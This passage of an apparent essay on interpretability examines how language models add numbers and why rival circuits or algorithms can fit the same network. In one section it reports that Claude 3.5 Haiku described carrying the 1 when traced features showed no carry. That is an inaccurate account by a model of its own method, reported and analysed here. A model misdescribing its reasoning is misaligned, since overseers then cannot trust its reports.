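Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. One account describes a unit that responds to sums ending in 5 as implementing a heuristic, while the other describes it as responding to a wave with period 10. A unit that responds to a range of sums might be responding to the slow wave with period 100. But Nikankin and colleagues also looked for remainders after division by numbers such as 7 and 13, which do not fit the four circles.

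The accounts differ more seriously over whether the model ever represents the sum in a single state. If layers 19 to 27 all read the same helix for $a + b$, that helix is a causal common factor in Davies's sense, and changing it should change everything that depends on the sum. If the model instead uses a bag of independent heuristics, it needs no such state. The evidence for a shared state is good in GPT-J and weaker in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method, and they allow that the Clock may be one of several methods used together. Each account may fit a different model better.

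When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the model makes these errors when reading the answer off the helix. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 85, 95 and 105 all lie at the same point, so the model has to separate them by other means. A forgotten carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but it requires last digits that add up to ten or more, and such sums were not significantly more common among these mistakes.

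### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the company, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for the model's layers that has 30 million features, few of them active at once, and identified which active features contributed to the answer. They then suppressed features in the real model to check whether the effects matched those contributions.

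Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

A rough estimate of a sum and its exact last digit can together determine the sum. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so only one of them can be less than five away from the estimate. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, for example, the sum must be 95. A model whose estimates were always off by less than five would get every two-digit sum right this way.

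The last-digit path also works outside arithmetic exercises. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model therefore uses the same mechanism for plain sums and dates, which is the kind of shared cause Evans and Davies asked for.

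Lindsey and colleagues don't report what share of Haiku's sums the two paths explain. They say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small part of the mechanism.

### Asking the model how it added

After Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked how it got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. The traced steps include a memorised sum of 6 and 9, which is consistent with the reply, but they don't include the carry.

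Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each ability. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe the schoolbook method. It learned to add through small changes to its weights that improved its answers, and neither process required its explanations to match its method.

The model might still carry the 1 in the part of the calculation that the researchers couldn't trace, so the case does not prove the reply false. But it removes the main reason for trusting the reply, since the model would probably describe the schoolbook method however it had added. A report is evidence about a method only if the states that produce the answer also affect the report. Researchers could test this by suppressing the rough-size path and asking again. If the new reply still described carrying the 1, the report would not depend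 on how the model had added.

Even an accurate report would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who would ask what the model means by "carry".

### Carries in newer models

*MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, includes a direct search for a schoolbook carry in a Llama model. The search used interchange interventions, which swap internal activations between pairs of sums. The carry failed the test completely when the pairs were chosen at random. It had seemed to pass with an earlier set of pairs, but in those the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did, so the swaps may have moved the tens digit instead.

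*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports largely separate circuits for each digit of the answer. In one experiment, the researchers had the model add 347 and 231, but replaced the state of the tens-digit circuit with its state from 347 + 482, where the tens digits add up to 12 and produce a carry. If that circuit also handled the carry, the hundreds digit should rise by one. Their interventions suggest that the model computes carries outside that circuit.

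Work from 2026 offers an idea of what the model might have in place of a schoolbook carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and studied its activations at each digit of the answer. To find the carry into a column, let $r_1$ be the total of the column to its right, $r_2$ the total of the next one, and so on, and compute

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \dots$$

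The carry is the whole-number part of $\Phi$. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$ and the hundreds column receives 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a slightly noisy estimate of $\Phi$ and rounds it down. Slight noise would not change the carry when $\Phi$ is 1.51, but it can easily raise 0.99 to 1, which makes the carry 1 instead of 0. This fits the errors they observed, which cluster where $\Phi$ is near a whole number and are often off by one.

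Their proposal resembles the two paths in Haiku because it combines an exact result for one column with an estimate of the amount carried from the right. However, much of the evidence is correlational and comes from the last layer, where the output digit is almost determined.

The same kind of error turns up in much larger models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10,000 sums each, with numbers of 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. All of them became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini that could run code. Many mistakes were *close carries*, where the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Others came from misaligning the digits of the two numbers. Together, these mistakes account for 87.9 per cent of Claude's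 errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini's.

Close-carry mistakes occur almost independently. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it should get a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.02$, it would have about an 82 per cent chance of getting a sum with ten close carries right. GPT-5 is also more accurate when the number of digits is a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits each.

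These results are consistent with the earlier studies, which used numbers small enough to fit in one token, but they limit how far those studies generalise. GPT-J's mistakes showed no link with carrying, but carrying is central to the mistakes newer models make on long numbers. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic "remains open".

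### Imperfect addition, many partial rules, or no single rule

We can describe a model like this in at least three ways: it follows addition imperfectly, it follows a long disjunction of partial rules, or it has several mechanisms but no single rule.

The disjunction would have the form "if the numbers are like this, answer so; if they are like that, answer so", with enough clauses to cover every case. But any finite list of outputs can be written this way, so the description is informative only if its clauses match separate parts of the model. In Llama3-8B they match poorly. Each clause would determine the answer to its cases by itself, but each heuristic only adds to the scores of possible answers, and removing all the units with one pattern leaves most answers intact. The model's method is closer to a vote, and choosing the answer with the most votes is a single procedure that covers every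 input.

Testing sums outside the range that researchers have tried could help to choose between the descriptions. If the model follows a disjunction of partial rules, it should fail where those rules stop applying, and a researcher who knew which ranges its units respond to could predict which unfamiliar sums it would get wrong. However, the problems the model failed had more applicable units than those it solved, which is evidence against this prediction, although only for familiar numbers.

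If the model follows addition imperfectly, its errors on unfamiliar numbers should resemble slips. They should become more common as the number of difficult steps in a sum increases, and removing an obstacle should improve accuracy on numbers of every kind. The independent close-carry errors fit this pattern well. The sudden collapse in accuracy that Barman and colleagues observed just beyond the trained lengths fits it only if those models failed to line up the digits.

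If the model has only several mechanisms, some should fail on unfamiliar numbers while others still work. To add 4,736 and 2,859 correctly, a model with only Haiku's two paths would need an estimate within five of the sum, 7,595. If its estimate were 40 too low, it would answer 7,555, with the right last digit and the wrong tens. GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 already look like this. The wording of the question might also change how much each mechanism contributes. GPT-J scored 80.5 per cent on numbers below 100 when the prompt told it to output only a number, and 23 per cent in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300 and no instruction. Since both the range and the wording changed, the two figures don't show how much the wording mattered.

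*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes tests that separate possible causes of failure in a small model that has learned only two-digit sums. One test puts a familiar sum in a new layout, such as 049 + 007. The next uses larger numbers without a carry into the hundreds, such as 241 + 320, and another adds that carry, as in 289 + 173. A model that fails at 049 + 007 has trouble with the layout, which reveals little about its rule for adding. A model that fails only at 289 + 173 can add digits in a new column but can't carry into it, as expected if separate mechanisms handle digits and carries.

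A model that uses separate mechanisms may still follow a single rule. The schoolbook method also has separate parts, a table of one-digit sums and a procedure for carrying, and a pupil who uses both is still adding. Haiku's two paths likewise make up a method of addition wherever the estimate is precise enough. So the function the model is supposed to compute can be addition, which it computes imperfectly, even though it gets its answers through several mechanisms.

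## When several circuits or algorithms pass the same test

Nobody can list every possible explanation of how a language model adds, so researchers who disagree about it may just need more experiments. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this difficulty by training networks so small that a computer could check the candidate explanations one by one. Each network takes two inputs, A and B, which are 0 or 1. It has two hidden layers of two to five units each and learns a logical function such as "and", "or" or *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are only four input pairs, so the extension is never in doubt, but it is still unclear which steps the network takes and which units carry them out.

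They tested two strategies that researchers also use on larger networks. In one, the researcher removes parts of the network until she has a circuit that still gives the right outputs, then works out what each remaining unit does. In the other, she writes a formula using "and", "or" and "not", then uses interchange interventions, or swaps, to look for units that match its intermediate results.

Each strategy can produce rival explanations in two ways. A search for circuits may find several circuits, or several readings of one circuit. With the swap test, several algorithms may pass, or one algorithm may pass in several places. Méloux and colleagues found all four kinds of rival, even though they accepted only perfect scores. In one XOR network with three units in each hidden layer, each of 85 circuits gave the right outputs by itself. These circuits had an average of 536 readings each, for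 a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers tried only two algorithms on this network, and both passed, in 159 places altogether.

### How the numbers change with size and training

Larger networks had far more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and the median number of places where an algorithm fits rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing, but the circuit figures are undercounts because the search skipped circuits that keep 70 per cent or more of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one place where an algorithm fits.

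Changes in training made less difference. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations for each, but the decline levelled off after four functions. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. Noise in the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but each circuit then had about seven times as many readings. Even untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute the right function had more than one explanation.

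Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Any working circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these.

Far fewer algorithms than circuits passed the test. In networks with three units per hidden layer, an average of 2.7 algorithms passed.

### Where the extra explanations come from

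The lists that Méloux and colleagues published for a second XOR network help explain the large totals. One unit in its first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. To treat the unit as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a threshold above which it counts as 1. At a threshold of 0.321, it counts as 1 only when both inputs are 0, while at a threshold near zero it counts as 1 unless both inputs are 1. Both readings fit the unit's activations, and each allows further readings of later units.

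Some readings differ only in cases that ordinary inputs never produce. Suppose one unit stands for "not both" and another for "neither". No input makes "neither" true and "not both" false, because the first requires both inputs to be 0 and the second requires both to be 1. The list gives two gates for a later unit that receives these signals, and they disagree only about this combination. Like plus and quus, the gates agree on every case that arises, except that here an experimenter could force the combination on the network and see what the later unit does. The circuit-first strategy doesn't require this test, since it uses ordinary inputs to evaluate readings.

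Other differences are only in the naming. In this network, the swap test rejected 52 of 56 formulas for XOR. Of the four that passed, one combines "A or B" with "not both", and another combines "both" with "neither". These two fit the same units and differ only in which state of a unit counts as 1 and which as 0. The remaining two compute XOR and then redundantly check that at least one input is 1. All four depend on whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, so I would count them as hardly more than one algorithm. This doesn't explain the larger counts, though, because Méloux and colleagues say those counts exclude variants that merely negate a gate.

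### Two algorithms in one network

Algorithms differ more seriously when their intermediate results differ. One can describe XOR as "A or B, but not both A and B", or as "A without B, or B without A":

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

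The two algorithms give the same output in every row. But when the input changes from 0, 0 to 1, 1, the intermediate results of "A without B, or B without A" stay the same, while both intermediate results of the other algorithm change.

A small invented network can pass the swap test for both. Its units are either on (1) or off (0). In the first hidden layer, $p$ is on if at least one input is 1, $q$ is on if both are, and $a$ copies A. The second hidden layer has two units:

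$$r = 1 \text{ if } p - q + a = 2 \qquad\qquad s = 1 \text{ if } p - q - a = 1$$

The output is 1 if $r$ or $s$ is on. On ordinary inputs, $r$ is on for "A without B" and $s$ for "B without A".

We can test "A or B, but not both" by running the network on 0, 0 and giving $p$ the value it has for 1, 1. Then $p$ is on while $q$ and $a$ stay off, so $s$ comes on and the output is 1. The algorithm predicts the same output, since "A or B" has become 1 while "A and B" is still 0. We can test the other algorithm by running the network on 0, 0 again and giving $r$ the value it has for 1, 0. The output is 1, as that algorithm predicts.

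When $p$ is on and $q$ is off, exactly one of $r$ and $s$ comes on, whatever the value of $a$. Otherwise, neither comes on. The output therefore depends on $p$ and $q$ just as "A or B, but not both" requires, and on $r$ and $s$ just as the other algorithm requires. So both algorithms score 100 per cent when we test each of these four units on all sixteen pairs of base and source inputs.

The network first computes $p$ and $q$, then uses them to compute $r$ and $s$. A longer algorithm with all five units as variables contains both short algorithms, each of which omits some steps but describes the rest correctly. The two short algorithms are still incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition, which covers explanations that give different algorithms for the same behaviour or put the same algorithm in different places. But as with the broad and fine descriptions of modular addition, having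 both does not make the network's steps indeterminate. Passing the test shows that an algorithm describes some of the steps correctly, and other algorithms may do so too.

### Spare copies or different mechanisms

Similarly, it matters little that there are several rival circuits if they all do the same work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that this is the case in Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as by giving D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers ran the same search with rare tokens, common tokens, two frequency bands in between and a control, and obtained 75 circuits from five models.

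The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but they also worked on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99 per cent of a circuit's performance. Repeating the search on tokens of the same kind also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the search, which removes connections one at a time. Where either of two connections would do, a small difference decides which one stays. As a check, they trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and their tests did detect that difference. They did not look for differences between features inside a component.

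Other experiments are harder to explain as copying. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2, an early language model, on a standard task called *indirect object identification*. The model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom sat down to eat, Tom passed the salt to" and should continue with "Anna", the name that occurs only once. The researchers searched for a part of the network that does this by itself, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two parts they found both ranked the right name above the other one every time. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they share only 96.

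Earlier researchers had found backup parts in GPT-2 that take over when others fail. Chen and colleagues argue that their result is different, because both parts matter in the undamaged model. But when they removed the first part and left everything else, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about what guessing would give, even though 93 per cent of the second part's connections were still in place. The second part therefore does the task when the rest of the network is switched off, but not when most of the rest is running. Since the whole network runs in ordinary use, the experiment is good evidence of what parts of GPT-2 can do alone, but weaker evidence that the model has two complete ways of doing the task.

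Copies do not account for every case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its rival circuits could not replace one another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different variants of the same task. Each circuit also worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. The model may handle the variants differently, in which case the circuits are not two explanations of one behaviour. The model's confidence may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of units in pre-trained language models and found that alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

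### Stricter tests

Researchers could also require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, with experimental evidence to justify any omissions, as Méloux and colleagues suggest. In the invented XOR network, this would exclude both short algorithms and keep the longer one. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts would be enough, because one extra unit seems a poor reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

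Many studies select a circuit's important connections but then test it with every outgoing connection of the components involved. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over a test that keeps only the selected connections. Another possible requirement is that a circuit stay stable when researchers replace their examples with others that mean the same. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that circuits can change substantially under such replacements, and it looks for circuits with a guarantee against this.

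A stricter test will rule out some of the rival circuits or algorithms, but different strict tests may rule out different ones. Researchers switch a unit off either by setting it to zero or by giving it a value from another input. In one of its studies, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that these two methods disagreed completely about the same units. Anyone who prefers one method needs to explain why that disturbance, rather than the other, shows what the network ordinarily does.

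### Explanations as tools

A less strict reply is that explanations need not be unique. On this pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues connect with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, an explanation is good if it serves the purpose someone has for it. For a network, this usually means predicting its behaviour and showing how to change it. Physicists, for example, can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, depending on which suits the problem. The two start from different quantities but make the same predictions.

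This view has already come up in a dispute about swaps. Aleksandar Makelov and others warned in 2023 that a swap can mislead by acting through a normally dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024 that an explanation found by distributed alignment search still lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute ends once both sides state what they want from an explanation.

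In the invented XOR network, which algorithm is more useful depends on the engineer's purpose. An engineer who wants the network to compute plain "or" should use the algorithm "A or B, but not both" and hold $q$ at 0. One who wants it to respond only to "A without B" should use the other algorithm and hold $s$ at 0. Both changes work, and neither engineer has reason to ask which algorithm is real.

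The pragmatic reply seems right for engineering, but it doesn't answer Quine's question about which rule guides a system, because its grounds for choosing an explanation depend on the person choosing.

### What finitely many interventions can certify

A claim about a network's mechanism can be well supported even if the network has no unique explanation. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied modular addition) worked out when a finite experiment can establish such a claim and how many trials it takes. They define a *certificate* as a rule for asserting a claim that keeps the risk of asserting it falsely below a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5 per cent, whatever the network is.

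Whether a certificate is possible depends on a quantity they write as $D^*$. Imagine all the networks for which the claim is false. $D^*$ measures how much evidence each trial gives, on average, against the one that is hardest to tell from the actual network, if the experimenter divides her trials among the available experiments as well as possible. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials will do. If it is greater than zero, a certificate is possible, and a procedure sure to reach one needs on average at least

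$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For example, He and colleagues built a network with loops and another without loops whose outputs match exactly at a chosen delay. An experimenter who sees only inputs and outputs at that delay can never tell which of the two she has, because $D^*$ is zero. Once she records a single inner unit, about 17 trials are enough to give odds of 20 to 1.

They then applied the theory to circuits. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to tell whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd, a task that extends XOR to longer sequences. Each network read one symbol at a time and carried six hidden values from each step to the next. All 30 got every sequence right. The researchers paused each network halfway through one sequence and replaced some of its hidden values with those from another. They looked for the fewest replacements that made the output follow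 the second sequence more than 90 per cent of the time. This number was two in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They found similar differences in language models. They tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same design on indirect object identification, using pairs of sentences that differ in which name occurs twice. They swapped *attention heads*, the units into which an attention layer divides its work. All six models chose the right name at least 98.9 per cent of the time. At the 90 per cent threshold, GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other models needed two. At 95 per cent, some of the five other models needed two heads and some needed three, even though those five differed only in their random starting point.

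These differences are real, but they may not be differences in algorithm. In one of the five models, the best pair of heads succeeded in 90.7 per cent of swaps, so raising the threshold to 91 per cent would increase its circuit from two heads to three without changing the model. In another test, one model's circuit at the 95 per cent threshold went from two heads to three and back during training, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. The swaps also took place at the last word of the sentence, so they show which heads carry the answer there but provide little evidence of how the model identified the repeated name.

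For a claim that some small set of heads is enough, $D^*$ has a simple form. If the best set succeeds with probability $\mu$ and the threshold is $\tau$, then

$$D^* = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

as long as $\mu$ is greater than $\tau$. In one model, the best pair succeeds 96.3 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 90 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of error, the formula gives a minimum of about 106 swaps, and the certificate typically took 528. In GPT-2 small, the best three heads succeed only 90.5 per cent of the time. The minimum is then around 20,000 swaps, and the certificate took about 94,000. A claim that is only just true is expensive to establish.

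He and colleagues audited seven newer models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks: indirect object identification, naming a country's capital, and multiple-choice questions. Before each audit they registered a claim of the form "at most $k$ heads suffice" and predicted a range for the work needed to certify it. They certified 220 of 223 such claims, and the work fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of those. The other three remain open, because failing to certify a claim does not show that it is false.

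This record is impressive, and it shows that claims about mechanism can be tested. But "at most $k$ heads suffice" is true if even one suitable set exists, and finding one doesn't rule out others. In the invented XOR network, one can certify that some set of two units carries the answer by swapping either $p$ and $q$ together or $r$ and $s$ together. One could also certify that the smallest circuit has exactly two units, since no single unit is enough. These results wouldn't rule out either algorithm, because each has its own pair.

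Researchers can sometimes rule out the other sets. By testing every smaller set of heads, He and colleagues certified 118 claims that no smaller set would suffice. They also tested all 10,296 pairs of heads in each of the five models that differ only in their starting point, and found exactly one pair per model that passed at 90 per cent. The location of the answer is therefore identifiable among pairs of heads, a result Méloux and colleagues almost never found in their tiny networks.

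The swaps show that the two heads carry the right name, but not which algorithm the model used to find it. The model could have detected which name was repeated, counted both names, or used some method nobody has thought of. To certify that only one algorithm fits, one would have to reject every other algorithm under every permitted way of matching its variables to the network's activations. A computer can work through the finite list of heads, but nobody has such a list of algorithms and mappings.

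## Whether any algorithm can be read into any network

A list of algorithms and mappings would be of little use if every algorithm fit under some mapping. Philosophers have known about this problem since at least 1988, when Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton. Like Kripke, he was arguing against functionalism. If having a mind consists in running the right program, and a rock runs every program of this type, then the rock has a mind.

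### The rock

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each one. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains Putnam's argument using an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam holds that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Between 12:00 and 12:07, he counts every physical state of the rock during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A, and every state during the other three minutes as B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the table requires. He only has to group the minutes differently to fit a different automaton.

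Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only a single run of the automaton, whereas the table also covers what would happen in other circumstances. Putnam's grouping doesn't ensure that the rock would still have gone on to a B state if something had jolted it at 12:03. And if the table contains states C and D, which this run never reaches, the grouping doesn't determine which physical states count as C or what would follow them. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "a state from minute 1, 3, 5 or 7" is not a natural state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

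Chalmers goes on to show that requiring the right behaviour in other circumstances is still not enough. Suppose the object contains a clock, which steps through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we label the clock's successive states with the automaton's successive states from its starting point. If this leaves out some state P, we turn the dial to 2, label the clock's first state P, and label the later ones with the states that follow P in the automaton's table. We continue with new dial settings until every state of the automaton has a physical counterpart. Whichever of these physical states the object were in, it would go on to the right next one. So any object with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers thinks most objects have both, and even marks on a rock can serve as a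 dial.

His remedy was to describe computations with a more structured kind of automaton. As Geiger and colleagues summarise it, each state of this automaton is a list of values, and the physical system must divide into parts whose causal relations match those between the values. For example, a system that implements an algorithm for comparing two pairs of items needs one part for each comparison.

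Interchange interventions test both of Chalmers's requirements, because they change one variable at a time and show what would happen. But how strict the requirement of separate parts is depends on what counts as a part. In hierarchical equality, the two comparisons corresponded to separate coordinates only after a rotation. If those coordinates count as parts, the coordinates that result from any other redescription may count too.

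### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if they all count, Putnam's problem returns. Their alignment map can be any *bijection* on each layer. This means that it gives every state of the layer its own set of coordinates, and that one can always translate the coordinates back into activations. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activations of layer $\ell$ on input $x$, and let $\text{out}_\ell(h)$ be the answer that the rest of the network gives when layer $\ell$ is in state $h$. The theorem has five assumptions:

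1. The possible inputs form a list $x_1, x_2, \dots$, which may be endless.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so that $h_\ell(x) \neq h_\ell(x')$ whenever $x \neq x'$.
3. In every layer, each possible answer $y$ has some state $h$ that leads to it, so that $\text{out}_\ell(h) = y$ without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
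5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the experimenter swaps only values that come from actual inputs or earlier swaps.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Texts and digital images can be listed. A layer that replaces negative numbers with zero may lose information, but Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely loses none. That proof treats activations as exact real numbers. An activation stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, so a single unit can't have a different value for every text. The third assumption can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though this seems to be rare. The fourth excludes algorithms with more successive steps than the network has layers. None of the five concerns how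 the network reaches its answers.

### The proof with four inputs

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a network that computes XOR. Suppose that it has a hidden layer with two units and that each of the four inputs puts this layer in a different state. The map gives these four states new coordinates:

| A, B | Output | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
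| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can read any intermediate result of any algorithm off the first coordinate, while the second preserves any other information the algorithm uses.

One algorithm for XOR copies A and outputs 1 if the copy differs from B. The copy is 0 when the first coordinate is 1 or 2, and 1 when it is 3 or 4. Another algorithm is a version of "A or B, but not both" whose only variable is "both", which is true only when the first coordinate is 4.

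To test them, we run the network on 0, 0 and replace the first coordinate with its value from the run on 1, 1, which gives (4, 1). The copying algorithm predicts an output of 1, because the copy is now 1 while B is still 0. The other algorithm predicts 0, because both inputs in the base run are 0.

The network's output depends on which activations (4, 1) stands for. No input produces this pair of coordinates, so whoever builds the map is free to choose those activations. Choosing an unused state of the layer from which the later layers output 1 makes the copying algorithm fit, and choosing one from which they output 0 makes its rival fit. The third assumption guarantees that both kinds of state exist, and there are many of each because a tiny change to such a state doesn't change the output.

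Of the sixteen possible pairs of coordinates, four belong to the ordinary inputs, and she can assign the other twelve as she likes. The two algorithms differ on seven of these twelve, so she needs two different maps. Each algorithm passes every swap under its own map. The general proof repeats this layer by layer for every input on the list. There are always enough distinct values, because there are more real numbers than inputs.

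Both tests use the same network. When the experimenter translates (4, 1) back into activations, she puts the layer into a state that someone chose because of the answer it produces, much as she had to write the answer into the circuit with the unread state. This meets Chalmers's demand about other circumstances, since the network would output 1 if its layer were in the chosen state. But with any one map, (4, 1) leads to only one answer, so at most one of the two algorithms can pass, and choosing between them means choosing a map.

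### Networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, using distributed alignment search with three types of map. The simplest leaves the units as they are, the next applies a linear map of the rotation type, and the most powerful is a separate, reversible neural network that can transform the activations nonlinearly.

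The first experiment used a three-layer network that solves hierarchical equality more than 99 per cent of the time. With linear maps, the algorithm that makes two comparisons fitted the earlier layers much better than the third, which might suggest that the comparisons take place early on. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparisons take place. The most powerful map also reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent in an untrained network with random weights.

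For one algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, since the layers do seem to retain the first item. That is plausible, but it also means that the maps people can train in practice don't yet fit every algorithm.

The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person who acts in the second part of the sentence (Tom, when he passes the salt to Anna) was named first or second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But before any training, the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm to models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. After training, they still aligned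 it to the two smallest models, which can't do the task, though less accurately.

A swap can produce the right name even in a model that can't find it. After each swap, the map turns the altered coordinates back into activations, and a powerful map can turn them into activations that lead to the right name. The score therefore measures the model and the map together.

Training does affect which maps succeed. The largest of these models began to master the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. An experimenter who used only the eight-layer map would have missed this change.

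### Restrictions on the map

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. A rotation can't send (4, 1) wherever the experimenter likes, because the positions of the ordinary states largely determine where everything else goes. There is also a physical reason to favour linear maps, because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums and can therefore directly use any variable that a weighted sum can read off. But networks also contain non-linear steps, and Sutter and colleagues see no prior reason to assume that networks store everything linearly. They cite evidence that some don't. They share the intuition that the linear results for Pythia are more informative, but admit that they can't justify it formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps, too, had learned part of the task.

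Another proposal is to count the map's complexity against it. Researchers had a similar debate about *probes*, small models that learn to read a variable off a network's activations. A powerful probe may compute the variable itself, so its high accuracy doesn't show that the network had computed it. Researchers proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring its description length, but the debate ended without agreement. For alignment maps, complexity is informative, since an untrained Pythia model needs a much more complex map than a trained one. But suppose that one algorithm fits with 97 per cent accuracy under a one-layer map and another fits perfectly under a four-layer map. To choose between them, we need to know how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and the swaps don't determine that. Whether simplicity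 could make one algorithm the one the network implements is a separate question.

A researcher can check an algorithm's fit to a trained network by trying the same type of map on a copy of the network with random weights. If the algorithm fits the copy equally well, its fit to the trained network is no evidence of anything the network learned.

One could also require that the map be learnable from a limited number of examples and then work on new inputs. The map in the proof would fail because building it takes complete information about every state, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. They tested the requirement by training the map on one set of names and evaluating it on another. Accuracy on the new names was low, so the map had not found a general variable for the order of the names. The advantage of this restriction over the others is that whether a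 map carries over to new names depends on the network and not only on the experimenter's preferences. But it doesn't specify how different the new inputs must be. The same kind of map had worked on new sentences that reused familiar names, even in untrained models.

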